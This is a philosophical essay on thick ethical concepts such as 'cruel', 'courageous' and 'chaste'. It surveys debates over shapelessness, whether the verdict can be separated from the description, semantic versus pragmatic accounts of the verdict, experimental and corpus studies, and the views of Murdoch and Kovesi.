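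A visitor to the manager's office might record what the staff call cruel and try to predict what they will call cruel next. Examples that Margaret Little gave in 2000 show why this would be difficult. Kicking a dog may be cruel, and so may teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but the pain a doctor inflicts during a spinal tap is not. The visitor's first rule, "causes pain", wrongly includes the spinal tap. "Causes pain on purpose" leaves out the forgotten invitation, and "causes pain without a medical reason" wrongly includes a referee who sends off a player in a cup final. The visitor can keep revising her rule, but she cannot tell which of the countless differences between two cases will matter to the staff, because she does not know what bothers them.

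Many people find this convincing. It is still a thought experiment, and its result might depend on how clever the visitor is and how long her record is. (Language models are an obvious thing to try, although the text they learn from is full of the insiders' evaluations.)

### Is there a hidden pattern?

The visitor could also succeed if cruelty has a descriptive formula that is not part of what "cruel" means. Water is H₂O, for example, although nobody could have found this out by reflecting on the meaning of "water". With such a formula, she could apply "cruel" to new cases without understanding why people care about cruelty. So the premise that outsiders must fail is plausible only if there is no such formula.

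Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's real point was that there may be no plain feature corresponding to each of our value words. He needed this point because he was writing against J. L. Mackie as well as Hare. Mackie also believed that there are such features, but he did not think that they were part of what the words mean. Shapelessness is the claim that the things a thick concept applies to have nothing in common that one can state without evaluative concepts. McDowell meant his point to cover thin concepts such as *good* as well. In Little's view, we cannot say what the kick, the teasing and the forgotten invitation in her examples have in common, or how they differ from the spinal tap, without using the concept of cruelty.

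Even if cruelty is shapeless, whether an act is cruel depends on the non-evaluative facts. If two acts and their circumstances are alike in every non-evaluative respect, either both acts are cruel or neither is. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the evaluative on the non-evaluative. It does not imply that all cruel acts share some non-evaluative feature. Someone who read a list describing every cruel act in history in complete, non-evaluative terms might still have no idea which new acts to add.

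Under Hare's formal criterion, as Roberts quotes it, whoever judges one case must make a similar judgment about any case that is exactly like it "or like it in the relevant respects". Shapelessness is compatible with judging exactly similar cases alike, so the manager still has to imagine the same lunch with the roles reversed. It is harder to reconcile with judging relevantly similar cases alike. If the list, the laughter and the nerves make this reading cruel, shapelessness allows all three to recur at a lunch where nobody is cruel, perhaps because the trainee wrote the list and begged the manager to read it. Roberts infers that judgments using shapeless concepts are not universalizable in this sense. Hare would respond by adding the authorship of the list to his principle. His opponents think there will always be another such detail, and one more example cannot prove either side right.

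McDowell said he was removing a prejudice against the idea that evaluative concepts are shapeless, not proving it. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that it would matter much if the idea were true. (He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on thick concepts, so that survey comes from someone with a side in the dispute.) He is willing to grant that cruelty is shapeless, meaning that nobody can say what all cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. But perhaps nobody can say what all pains have in common, across every creature that feels them, without using the concept of pain, and *painful* is still a descriptive concept. Even *horse* and *red* are notoriously hard to define in other terms. So the failure to define "cruel" in other words may show that cruelty can't be reduced to something else, but it doesn't show that evaluation is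 the reason.

A defender of McDowell can point out that the visitor already has the concepts of pain, malice and indifference, and is still lost. Väyrynen can answer that a person who had every concept except *painful* would be lost too. McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thought that people can continue a series of numbers correctly only because of inclinations they acquired when they were taught how. But then, as Väyrynen replies, shapelessness has no special consequences for ethics. Väyrynen seems to be right that Little's examples cannot settle the matter. The answer depends on whether the visitor could learn "cruel" as people learn "painful", from examples and with no hint that anyone disapproves, and the two sides disagree about that.

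### Splitting the concept without a complete description

*Cruel* may combine a description with a verdict even if all evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no descriptive pattern. If *bad* has no such pattern, a concept that consists of some description plus *bad* may have none either, because applying it requires knowing which things are bad. Elstein and Hurka make this point about McDowell's related claim that no general principles can capture moral judgments. If that claim is true of both thin and thick judgments, it cannot show that thick concepts don't contain thin ones.

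Elstein and Hurka also find a gap in the disentangling argument. Its first premise assumes that the descriptive part of a thick concept determines by itself what the concept applies to. "Kraut" works this way, since one can find out who is German without evaluating anyone. Elstein and Hurka concede that Hare analysed thick terms this way and that the argument is persuasive against him. But a separabilist doesn't have to follow Hare, and they offer two other patterns of analysis.

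The one they use for justice leaves part of the description open. To say that a distribution is just means, roughly, that

- it is good; and
- it has certain properties, which the meaning of "just" does not specify, that belong to it as a distribution; and
- those properties make any distribution that has them good.

An egalitarian thinks equality makes a distribution just, while someone who believes in desert thinks reward in proportion to merit does. The meaning of "just" leaves this open, so the two disagree about one concept rather than using the word in different senses. But "distributively just" applies only to distributions, so it would be a mistake to use it of helping a stranger. An outsider who has learned only this descriptive part can't tell which distributions people will call just until she finds out which ones they think good.

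Jonathan Dancy, a defender of inseparability, objected to an earlier proposal of this kind by Allan Gibbard. He argued that if a term has any descriptive meaning, that could be the whole meaning of some neutral term. Elstein and Hurka can accept this. The neutral term for "just" would apply to all distributions, just and unjust alike, so an outsider who had mastered it still couldn't predict how anyone uses "just". This is a good answer, since Dancy's point threatens their view only if the descriptive part alone has to determine what the term applies to.

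For virtues and vices they place a second evaluation inside the description. To call an act courageous means, roughly, that

- it is good; and
- in doing it, someone accepts harm, or a risk of harm, to herself for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm; and
- any act with this feature is good because of it.

Nobody can tell which acts are courageous without some view about which goals are worth the risk, and an outsider will not get that view from the descriptive part of "courageous" alone. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous if the survival of Greek civilization mattered more than their deaths. A man who risks his life to stop a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. People who disagree about goals will also disagree about courage. If a woman gives up her career for a purely symbolic protest, people who value symbolic acts in themselves may call her courageous,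 while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

An inseparabilist might reply that we use our understanding of courage to judge whether a goal is good enough for courage. Elstein and Hurka think that the goodness of the goal explains the courage, whichever we notice first. They add that if every virtue had its own standard of a good goal, a person could know that a goal was worth dying for and still have to ask whether it was worth sticking to, which would be very odd.

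### Is cruelty indifference to something bad?

Elstein and Hurka apply the pattern they use for courage to *cruel* as well. Hilary Putnam had argued that "causes deep suffering" could not be its descriptive part. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, whereas someone who debauches a young person to keep her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply by adding a motive and by replacing pain with whatever is bad for the victim. Written out, their suggestion is that to call an act cruel means, roughly, that

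- it is bad; and
- in doing it, someone causes something bad for another, either because she wants it or without caring about it; and
- any act with this feature is bad because of it.

This also fits Little's examples. The kick and the teasing hurt their victims, the forgotten invitation may show that nobody cared, and the doctor neither wants the pain of the spinal tap nor is indifferent to it. It also helps explain the argument about the lunch. A manager who believes that a little humiliation is good for newcomers will deny that she did anything bad to the trainee. The critic who calls her cruel disagrees with her about that and about her motives.

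But the analysis also counts acts that aren't cruel. A man who double-parks for ten minutes without caring whom he blocks in is indifferent to something bad he causes for others, yet he is inconsiderate and hardly cruel. Requiring serious harm would exclude too much, since a few minutes of teasing can be cruel without doing serious harm. Nor does it help to leave the description partly open, as in the case of justice, and say only that the act has *some* feature of this general kind that makes it bad. The driver's act would still qualify, because his indifference does make it bad. The concept *bad* cannot separate cruel acts from other bad acts in the same area, since it applies to all of them, so the analysis needs some other way to do so.

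Elstein and Hurka challenge their opponents to say which evaluative judgments such an analysis leaves out. The judgment that an act is cruel rather than merely inconsiderate seems to be one. But they call their analyses sketches, and a more careful description might capture the distinction.

Stephan Burton offered a different analysis in 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the word *selfish*. On this analysis, a selfish act is bad in a certain way *in virtue of some particular instance of* putting oneself before others, while other instances need not be bad. For example, it may not be selfish to take a benefit for yourself when you could have given an equally large one to each of two other people, but it may be selfish if there are seven. An outsider who knows only that selfishness involves putting oneself first cannot predict which instances are selfish, so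 Burton's analysis avoids the disentangling argument.

It is hard to say which further details matter. If only someone who already understands selfishness can pick them out, the analysis is circular. According to Elstein and Hurka, Burton also gives up universalizability, because he thinks that no narrower description, even in principle, covers just the instances that make an act bad. Hare would have refused to give up universalizability.

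In his Expansion View, from 2020, Brent Kyle suggests that thick concepts are thin ones with something added, in the way that people in conversation take "Chuck is ready" to mean that he is ready to party or ready for work, depending on the context. *Kind*, for example, is roughly *good to someone as an end*, and *courageous* is roughly *true to a good cause despite risk*. The added words do not have to form a description that fits all kind acts and no others, so the disentangling argument does not apply.

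But many reckless acts also fit the formula for courage. A man who runs into a burning house with no equipment and no chance of reaching anyone is true to a good cause despite the risk. One could exclude him by adding that the act must not be reckless, but *reckless* is itself a thick concept, and it is hard to explain without saying how it differs from courage. It is fairly easy to find a description that covers the clear cases, but much harder to exclude neighbouring concepts without mentioning them. Kyle offers his formulas only as rough approximations, yet he faces much the same problem as Burton, and as anyone who wants to keep the careless driver out of the analysis of *cruel*.

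### Concepts without parts

Inseparabilists expect this trouble to continue. Roberts illustrates the point with *tactful*. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. It can even be tactful to interrupt someone who is about to make an embarrassing blunder. Inseparabilists can accept, as a rough guide, that tactful acts have something to do with other people's feelings, but they deny that adding more description could turn this guide into an exact rule.

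Roberts sees that the lack of a descriptive pattern does not amount to inseparability. Somebody could agree that tactful acts follow no such pattern and still analyse *tactful* as *good because of some feature to do with people's feelings*, adding that these features have nothing else in common. To rule out this analysis, an inseparabilist has to make the stronger claim that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right and not a way of calling it good.

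Separabilists can say that *cruel* is evaluative because *bad* is one of its parts. Inseparabilists deny that it has such a part, so they need another reason to class it with *bad* rather than with *painful*. The difficulty of defining *cruel* cannot be that reason if Väyrynen is right that descriptive concepts are just as hard to define.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy holds that evaluative concepts matter to action without further explanation. The presence of water matters to what I should do if I am thirsty or lost in a desert, but no further fact of this kind is needed to explain why it matters that an act would be courageous. By the same reasoning, a person who could tell cruel acts from all others, but had no idea why anyone would want to, would not fully have the concept of cruelty. How a concept matters can vary with the situation. Rudeness, for example,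 is usually out of place, sometimes neutral, and occasionally exactly what the situation calls for.

This fits the way people use such words, but it relies on a disputed view of reasons. Bernard Williams, himself an inseparabilist, held that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to her motivations. On that view, courage matters no more in itself than water does. *Chaste* is also a problem for Dancy, because many people who understand the concept deny that chastity gives anyone a reason for anything.

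Roberts later proposed that a concept is evaluative because it ascribes an evaluative property, and she gave three conditions for such a property. It is tied to human concerns and purposes. Various underlying features can produce it, but none of them is necessary. Those features produce it only in the right circumstances. Cruelty seems to meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that evolutionary fitness seems to meet them too, even though a biologist who calls a beetle fit in this sense is not praising it.

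In 2017, Simon Kirchin relaxed the idea of evaluation so that a concept can be evaluative even when the speaker expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Whether it is evaluative depends, at least in part, on how central its positive and negative uses are to our understanding of it, and people can disagree about how central they are. On this view, *brutal* easily counts as evaluative even when a commentator uses it neutrally. But *contorted* and even *similar* may count too, which would make it hard to see what an evaluative concept contrasts with.

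In 2013, Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compared thick concepts to colours to preserve a close connection between words like *brutal* and *bad*. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as coloured plus some other feature, because the only feature that would work is redness. They suggest that brutality is likewise a specific way of being bad, although *brutal* can't be split into *bad* and something else. If so, calling an act brutal condemns it because calling it bad does, and *brutal* is more informative than *bad* for the same reason that *red* is more informative than *coloured*.

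This proposal is attractive, but thick concepts differ from colours in two ways. An act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas nothing can be both red and yellow all over. Harcourt and Thomas could probably accept that difference. The more damaging one is that a red thing must be coloured, while many philosophers believe that a rude act need not be bad. One could reply that rudeness is always bad in one respect, even when a rude remark is the right thing to say. But then one would have to say something similar about every thick concept, including that chastity is always good in one respect.

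### What is left of Hare's account

The disentangling argument threatens the version of separability on which a plain description picks out the cruel acts and the speaker then adds a verdict. Hare held this version, and it matters to his method because he wanted the factual premise of a moral argument to contain only words with a definite, non-evaluative test. If Elstein and Hurka are right, "the reading was cruel" fails that standard because it already includes the judgment that the humiliation was bad for the trainee. A follower of Hare could state that judgment separately and ask whether she can prescribe it universally. Her argument would be longer but would still have the form Hare wanted.

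If the inseparabilists are right, nobody can split *cruel* into a description and a verdict. People could still universalize, but only by using the concept, for example by asking whether they can accept that nobody may treat a newcomer cruelly. The formal test would then depend on a concept that it could not replace. None of the arguments so far shows that the inseparabilists are right. Their best evidence is that the proposed analyses keep running into neighbouring concepts, but we would also expect this if *cruel* had parts that were hard to describe.

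A more modest claim for thick concepts is easier to defend. A word such as "cruel" lets a speaker indicate roughly what makes something wrong. If a colleague describes every detail of a lunch and adds only that it was wrong, her objection might be that it ran twenty minutes over. If she calls it cruel, we know roughly what she objects to. Perhaps she could convey this in other words, but she would have to do more than add a verdict to a description.

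All of these analyses, on both sides, assume that the condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel". Simon Blackburn and Väyrynen deny this. If the condemnation comes only from how people use the word, the concept contains no verdict to separate from the description.

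## Is the verdict part of the word's meaning or of its use?

Calling a child athletic is usually praise, but hardly anyone thinks the praise is part of what "athletic" means. Blackburn and Väyrynen think "cruel" conveys condemnation in a broadly similar way.

If "cruel" works like that, thick concepts lose much of the importance that philosophers have claimed for them. A description of the lunch might entail that the manager was cruel, but it would not follow that she did anything bad, so words like "cruel" and "rude" could not be used to derive an "ought" from an "is". People also would not need an irreducibly evaluative concept to think about cruelty. The colleague would be describing the reading and leaving the others to infer her verdict.

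The dispute is about whether the overall verdict, that the reading was bad because of its cruelty, is part of the meaning of "cruel". Elstein and Hurka's analysis also includes a smaller evaluation, that something bad happened to the victim, which could be part of the word's meaning whichever side is right. So even if Väyrynen is right about the overall verdict, Hare could not automatically use "The reading was cruel" as a plain statement of fact.

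### How a sentence can convey a verdict

Philosophers of language distinguish several ways in which a speaker can get information across, and each has suggested an account of thick terms.

- Semantic content: someone who says that Tom is a bachelor has said that he is unmarried, and if he is married, she has said something false. On the semantic view, which is the most widely held, "cruel" contains "bad in a certain way" much as "bachelor" contains "unmarried".
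- Presupposition: someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes for granted that she joined it. Cepollaro and Stojanovic (2016), in *Hybrid Evaluatives*, defend an account of this kind. On such an account, "Sarah is generous" states roughly that Sarah gives without expecting anything back, and presupposes that this is a good way to be.
- Conventional implicature: "Shaq is tall but agile" is true if he is tall and agile. The word "but" adds that this is surprising, and "cruel" might add condemnation in the same way. Hardly anyone has argued for this account at length.
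- Conversational implicature: B, asked whether she is coming to a party, answers "I have to work." She has not said no, but her listener assumes that the answer is relevant and works out that she isn't coming. Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick terms convey evaluation like this.
- Background content: on Väyrynen's view, the main point of calling a show lewd is to say what kind of show it was. The speaker takes for granted that such shows are bad, and this is normally "not at issue" in the conversation. Her listeners pick it up because they know that people around them rarely use "lewd" neutrally.

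### Taking the verdict back

B can add, without contradicting herself, that she doesn't mean she won't be coming. But a person who says that Tom is a bachelor cannot go on to say that she doesn't mean he is unmarried. Linguists use this difference as a test for conversational implicature. For the lunch example, the test sentence is "What the manager did was cruel, but I'm not saying anything bad about it", which sounds wrong to most philosophers who have considered such sentences.

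Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested the intuitions of ordinary speakers. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of 779, after excluding those who failed a training round on the word "contradict". Participants were divided into seven groups and read several statements by a woman called Sally, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). For comparison, some groups read sentences in which Sally took back a conversational implicature (Zoe ate some of the cookies, but perhaps all of them) or a consequence of a word's meaning (this is a couch, but perhaps not furniture).

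| What Sally took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A consequence of a word's meaning | 7.33 |
| The verdict of a negative thick term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| The verdict of a negative thick term, about character | 7.21 |
| The verdict of a positive thick term, about character | 6.22 |
| The verdict of a positive thick term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| An implicature that arises in most contexts | 3.04 |
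| An implicature that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |

As a group, the thick terms scored slightly but significantly lower than the consequences of meaning, and much higher than the implicatures. Willemsen and Reuter think this result supports the semantic view but doesn't fully fit it. "Cruel", applied to behaviour, scored 8.05, almost the same as the items about a couch (8.07) and a widow (8.14). "Honest" scored only 5.12, near the middle of the scale, which gives some support to Jackson's doubt about whether the word is evaluative at all.

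Väyrynen objects in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this does not support the semantic view, because failing the test shows only that the verdict isn't an ordinary conversational implicature. Presuppositions also fail it, since "I regret joining the party, and I never joined" sounds close to a contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that high ratings would not rule out the accounts based on presupposition and conventional implicature. They classify Väyrynen as a defender of conversational implicature, but he denies this, arguing that speakers can't directly cancel the verdicts he has in mind.

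The small gap between thick terms and consequences of meaning does not settle the question either. In a commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro explains how each side can account for it. A semanticist may say that some participants read the thick word non-literally so that Sally would not be contradicting herself. A pragmatist, who locates the verdict in use, may say that "rude" goes with criticism so regularly that listeners find it hard to set the criticism aside.

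The second part of Väyrynen's objection is that a speaker who cannot withdraw a verdict after using a word may still be able to suspend it less directly.

### Calling Isolde chaste without praising her

A person with no opinion about sexual restraint might say, "Whether or not this is a good thing, one can truthfully and neutrally call Isolde chaste." Eklund imagines a carnival-goer who had a lot of fun but complains that the carnival wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. If "lewd" partly meant "bad for being sexually explicit", she would be hoping for a carnival that was worse in that respect. Many people find her remark coherent.

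These examples favour treating the verdict as a presupposition that depends on the conversation, or as Väyrynen's background content. They count against conventional implicature, because "Whether or not Shaq's agility is surprising, he is tall but agile" sounds wrong. Semanticists have to say that the speakers are not using "chaste" and "lewd" literally, or that the sentences are odder than they seem. The non-literal reading is easier to defend for the sentence about Isolde, where "neutrally" signals such a use much as scare quotes would. The carnival-goer gives no such signal, although people do say playfully that they hope a party will be wicked.

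The examples also use words that many people object to. "Whether or not it was a bad thing, one can truthfully and neutrally call the reading cruel" seems worse than the sentence about Isolde. Väyrynen can explain this by custom, since few people want to use "cruel" neutrally. A semanticist can say that condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel", whatever is true of "chaste". Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, so their experiment cannot decide between these explanations.

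Negation and questions give the pragmatists another argument. People who object to "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but also to say that she isn't, to ask whether she is, or to say that if she is, so is Tristan. The last three don't commit the speaker to Isolde's being chaste. If praise were just part of what a speaker asserts by calling someone chaste, it should disappear along with that commitment, as the claim that Tom is unmarried does when someone says he isn't a bachelor. Presuppositions and other background assumptions normally survive in such sentences. "I regret joining the party" and "I don't regret joining the party" both take for granted that the speaker joined. Conversational implicatures usually don't survive. "I have to work", said in reply to an invitation, implies that the speaker can't come, but "I don't have to work" doesn't.

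Brent Kyle defends the semantic view by explaining why people who object to the word "chaste" also avoid it in denials, questions and conditionals. He explains denials separately from the other two. Saying that somebody isn't happy usually suggests that he is unhappy, and saying that Isolde isn't chaste likewise suggests that she is unchaste, which an objector does not want to suggest about anyone. Asking whether Isolde is chaste, or saying what follows if she is, treats it as possible that she is chaste. An objector who takes praise to be part of the word's meaning has ruled that out for everybody.

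Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, prefer a single explanation, which is that cooperative speakers give as much relevant information as they can. If I thought nobody was bad for being sexually explicit, I would say there are no lewd people. By saying only that Mick isn't lewd, I suggest that some people are.

So the semantic view can explain the reluctance, but it also implies that nobody is chaste if sexual restraint is not good in any way. This is because it takes "chaste" to mean, in part, "good for being sexually restrained". Eklund doubts that objectionable words apply to nothing in this way. He has explored the possibility that the meaning of "chaste" is inconsistent, so that it entails praise even though competent speakers can reject the praise and keep using the word. Väyrynen's account avoids the problem because it allows Isolde to be chaste even if there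 is nothing good about it. He also appeals to Grice's Razor, the principle that a word's meaning should not include what general facts about conversation already explain. But this favours his account only if one conversational explanation covers all the cases, and it isn't obvious that people convey exactly the same evaluation when they ask whether Isolde is chaste as when they deny it.

### Frugal hosts and cruel fun

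"Frugal" is usually praise, but Blackburn pointed out that it is a criticism of somebody whose main job is providing hospitality. Hare wrote that the cruelty of an action may be "just what made it such fun". It may seem that people could not use the words in these ways if praise were part of the meaning of "frugal" and condemnation part of the meaning of "cruel".

Speakers could reverse a thick term's usual verdict even if that verdict were part of the word's meaning, because what a speaker means can differ from what her words mean, as in sarcasm. Dancy suggests a different answer, that thick terms are evaluative in meaning but that this meaning allows different verdicts in different contexts. Hare's case may not require either answer, since a bully can enjoy an act partly because he knows it is bad. Pragmatists can easily explain reversals, because what people suggest with a word often varies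 with the situation, but the examples are not strong evidence against the semantic view.

### "I find him generous"

Felka and Franzén also criticize the two accounts on which the verdict is conventional but not part of what the speaker asserts. Words that carry conventional implicatures tend to have neutral counterparts, such as "and" for "but" and "German" for "Kraut". It is hard to find one for "heroic" or "rude".

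The view that the verdict is presupposed faces different problems. Speakers can usually turn a presupposition into a condition, as in "If there is exactly one president, the president is a Democrat." Yet "If overt sexual behaviour is bad, then Mick is lewd" sounds odd. Also, if France has no king, "The king of France is bald" seems neither true nor false, whereas "Mick is lewd" can be true or false, depending on his behaviour, even if nothing is wrong with lewdness. Cepollaro and Stojanovic reply to the first point that some presuppositions are also hard to turn into conditions, such as the assumption behind "she". Felka and Franzén think their example sounds odd for another reason, because it uses "she" for somebody called John.

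Felka and Franzén then propose a new test, taken from the linguist Oswald Ducrot. "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" is fine, but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" is not. Both speakers think the teacher is nice, but the second only presupposes it. So "find" seems to require that the evaluation be part of what the speaker asserts. Since "I find him generous" is fine, they conclude that a speaker who calls someone generous asserts the evaluation.

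But "I find these injections painful" is equally natural, and "painful" is plausibly descriptive. Perhaps "find" goes with words whose application depends on how things strike the speaker. Felka and Franzén consider a related objection, that the test picks out vague words like "tall". They answer that "I find Stette taller than Bergman" sounds wrong, while the same sentence with "nicer" does not. But "I find these injections more painful than the last ones" sounds right, so their answer does not cover "painful". They also leave open whether Väyrynen's purely pragmatic account could be correct.

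Slurs fail the test, since "I find Klaus a Kraut" is odd. They also resist indirect suspension more strongly than thick terms. Saying "whether or not it's a bad thing" first does not make it neutral to call Hans a "Kraut", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on thick concepts observes. If so, contempt may be tied to slurs in a different way than evaluation is to thick terms, whereas Cepollaro and Stojanovic give one account of both. The boundary between slurs and thick terms need not be sharp. *Can morphology inform philosophy?* (2026) studies pejoratives in a large collection of Italian web texts, looking at those that combine a word for a social group with a suffix. Their offensiveness varies more than one would expect of slurs, but the reference to a group makes the offence fairly hard to cancel. The paper therefore proposes a continuum.

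### Is praise easier to withdraw than blame?

In Willemsen and Reuter's experiment, all six positive words got lower contradiction ratings than their negative counterparts. One possible explanation they considered is that people can easily think of someone being honest at the wrong moment, but can hardly think of cruelty that is right. This explains less well why the difference also appeared for character, since an honest character is harder to see as a fault than one tactless remark. Another possibility is that participants were stricter with Sally, the speaker, when she took back an insult, because insults damage reputations. If so, the ratings partly measure disapproval of Sally, and the high rating for "cruel" may exaggerate how close the verdict is to the word's meaning.

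Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same difference between thin terms such as "good" and "bad". Nearly everyone takes "good" to be evaluative in meaning. If speakers can nevertheless withdraw its praise more easily than the blame in "bad", the lower ratings for "honest" and "courageous" are poor evidence that their praise lies outside their meaning. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, used three further experiments to develop the idea that positive terms have a second, weaker use. For example, one can call a cashier honest for giving the right change without particularly admiring her.

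More recent results cast doubt on whether this difference exists. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) combined the cancellation test with missing-word and free-association tasks in English, Dutch and Italian. It found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, but it did find that thick terms behave differently from descriptive words with equally pleasant or unpleasant associations. Until somebody explains the conflict with the earlier experiments, it would be premature to adopt one theory for "cruel" and another for "kind".

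### Truly courageous, truly sunny

"Sunny" and "honest" have the same positive score in a dictionary that computer scientists use to measure the sentiment of texts, but only "honest" normally expresses approval. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) looked for a way to tell such words apart by how people use them. They reasoned that "truly" and "really" often strengthen an evaluation, so people will say "truly honest" more readily than "truly sunny".

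They chose 45 adjectives and counted how often each followed "truly" and "really" in a large corpus of American English. For every thousand uses of "courageous", 2.74 followed "truly" and 4.22 followed "really". The averages for all the adjectives were 0.84 and 5.60. Dividing the rates for "courageous" by these averages gives 3.3 and 0.75, and the mean of the two, about 2.0, is its score. Scores averaged 2.31 for thin terms, 0.99 for moral thick terms, 0.25 for words with merely pleasant or unpleasant associations, and 0.22 for plain descriptive words. "Very" showed no such pattern.

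After the researchers set aside "awful" and "disgusting" as outliers, a statistical model based on these scores classified 39 of 43 adjectives as they had. Calling every word evaluative would have matched their classification for only 24. One of the model's four errors was "cruel", which it classified as non-evaluative even though the word had the highest contradiction rating of all the thick terms in the cancellation experiment. The two methods evidently measure different things, and a low score shows at most that people seldom emphasize a word with "truly" or "really".

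The corpus study gives some evidence that evaluative adjectives form a real class, although the researchers relied partly on their own intuitions to sort the words beforehand. It does not show whether the evaluation is part of the words' meaning or comes from how people use them. If Väyrynen is right that people customarily use "courageous" to praise, we would expect them to say "truly courageous" just as often as if praise were part of its meaning.

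### Cruel, but what should he have done?

Willemsen and Judith Martens asked whether thick terms also convey what somebody should do. In one study, participants imagined Sally listing the points for and against an option and writing down that it would be, say, cruel. Thick terms counted strongly for or against the option, but descriptive terms did not. In another, Sally called what Jim had done cruel but added that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. The contradiction ratings for every thick term were below the scale's midpoint and even lower than those for conversational implicatures. Willemsen describes both studies without giving figures, so it is hard to say how large the effects were.

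If the result holds, people find it nearly contradictory to call an act cruel and say they aren't criticizing it, but they see little contradiction in calling it cruel and saying they have no view about what the agent should have done. This fits less well with Hare's view that a word's evaluative meaning is prescriptive than with Williams's weaker claim about how thick concepts guide action. A colleague who calls the reading cruel has then given a reason against it, but she may still have to decide whether the manager should have kept the list in her pocket.

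## Is moral reasoning a kind of interpretation?

Suppose one colleague thinks the reading was cruel and another thinks it was harmless teasing. They saw the same lunch and speak the same language, so neither a recording nor a dictionary would settle the matter. Several philosophers think the colleagues need to interpret the concept of cruelty, working out what it requires in this case by considering its point and the cases nobody disputes. If moral reasoning is mostly like this, thick concepts play much of the role that Hare assigned to logic and preferences.

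### A mother-in-law looks again

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a change of moral outlook that involves no change in outward behavior. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reprints the passage, from her essay "The Idea of Perfection". A mother, M, believes that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but brusque, lacking in dignity and "always tiresomely juvenile". M is a very correct person and behaves beautifully to D throughout. In time M suspects that she has been snobbish and narrow-minded, and she looks at D again. She comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and gay rather than noisy. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so the change cannot affect how M treats her.

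Murdoch was attacking the view, which she found in Hare and others, that moral life consists of collecting the facts and then choosing what to do. M makes no choice. Even at the beginning, she could have prescribed her own conduct for every mother-in-law, yet many readers think she has improved.

Hare could reply that M has kept her description of D and changed only her attitude to it, since D is as loud and informal as before. But the new words also describe D differently. An undignified person fails to keep up a standard, while a spontaneous one acts without calculation, so M should now expect D to be as unguarded when she apologizes as when she answers back. M could be wrong about this, or, as Murdoch recognized, she could be talking herself into liking D for her son's sake. Her second view is better than her first only if it fits more of what D does and owes less to M's snobbery. Jack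 Samuel takes this to be Murdoch's idea of moral progress, a process of getting clear about the social and moral world that can be unflattering to the person going through it.

But "undignified" is as thick as "spontaneous". M saw D badly with one set of thick concepts and better with another, and the example gives no general way to tell which set to use.

### What a concept is for

In *Moral Notions* (1967), the philosopher Julius Kovesi looked for an answer in the reasons people have for forming concepts. Tables can be made of wood or steel and have one leg or six. Kovesi called such variations the material elements of the concept. They are all tables because of the concept's "formal element", which AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy* describes as "the reason why we have the concept". (This is unrelated to formal criteria such as Hare's.) Someone who had catalogued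 every table in the world, but did not know that people sit at them to eat and write, could not tell whether a tree stump at a picnic counts as a table.

In Kovesi's view, moral concepts work the same way. Poisoning a rival looks nothing like pushing him off a roof, but people class both as murder for the same reason. According to a contemporary review of *Moral Notions*, more general moral concepts are built from specific ones. The material elements of *vice* include murder, lying and adultery, each of which has material elements of its own.

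This suggests why the visitor failed to learn "cruel" from a record of what the staff called cruel. She looked for a feature that a kicked dog shares with a forgotten guest, when she should have asked why anyone would want one word for both. It also suggests that she can learn the word without sharing the staff's values. She needs to understand their reason for grouping these cases, much as a person who dislikes chess can understand the purpose of checkmate.

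Kovesi did not think that being evaluative sets moral concepts apart from others. For example, the reason for having tables also provides a standard for judging them, and nobody finds the step from "wobbly" to "bad table" mysterious. He complained that moral philosophers felt obliged to perform a "ritual" of justifying the move from description to evaluation before saying anything else.

According to the abstract of *Kovesi's Moral Point of View*, Kovesi held that people form a concept from a point of view that anybody can take, even if not everybody cares to. But he declined to explain what the *moral* point of view is. Two people who disagree about whether an act is cruel may also disagree about why we have the concept, and Kovesi offers them little help.

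Kovesi may also have made moral concepts too decisive. The encyclopedia article *Julius Kovesi* lists murder, prejudice, stealing and cruelty as his examples of "complete" moral concepts, which people form entirely from the moral point of view. He thought that once we know a killing was murder, there is no further question of whether it was wrong. Willemsen and Martens's study suggests that ordinary speakers treat "cruel" as less decisive.

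### "Unjust" in place of "morally wrong"

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) argued that philosophers should stop using the moral "ought" if they could. In her view, this "ought" implies a verdict, like a court's verdict of guilty, and it made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver. Without that belief, she thought, people who say "morally ought" are like people who still use the word "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law. Aristotle did ethics without a general word for the morally forbidden, using words for being unjust or disgraceful.

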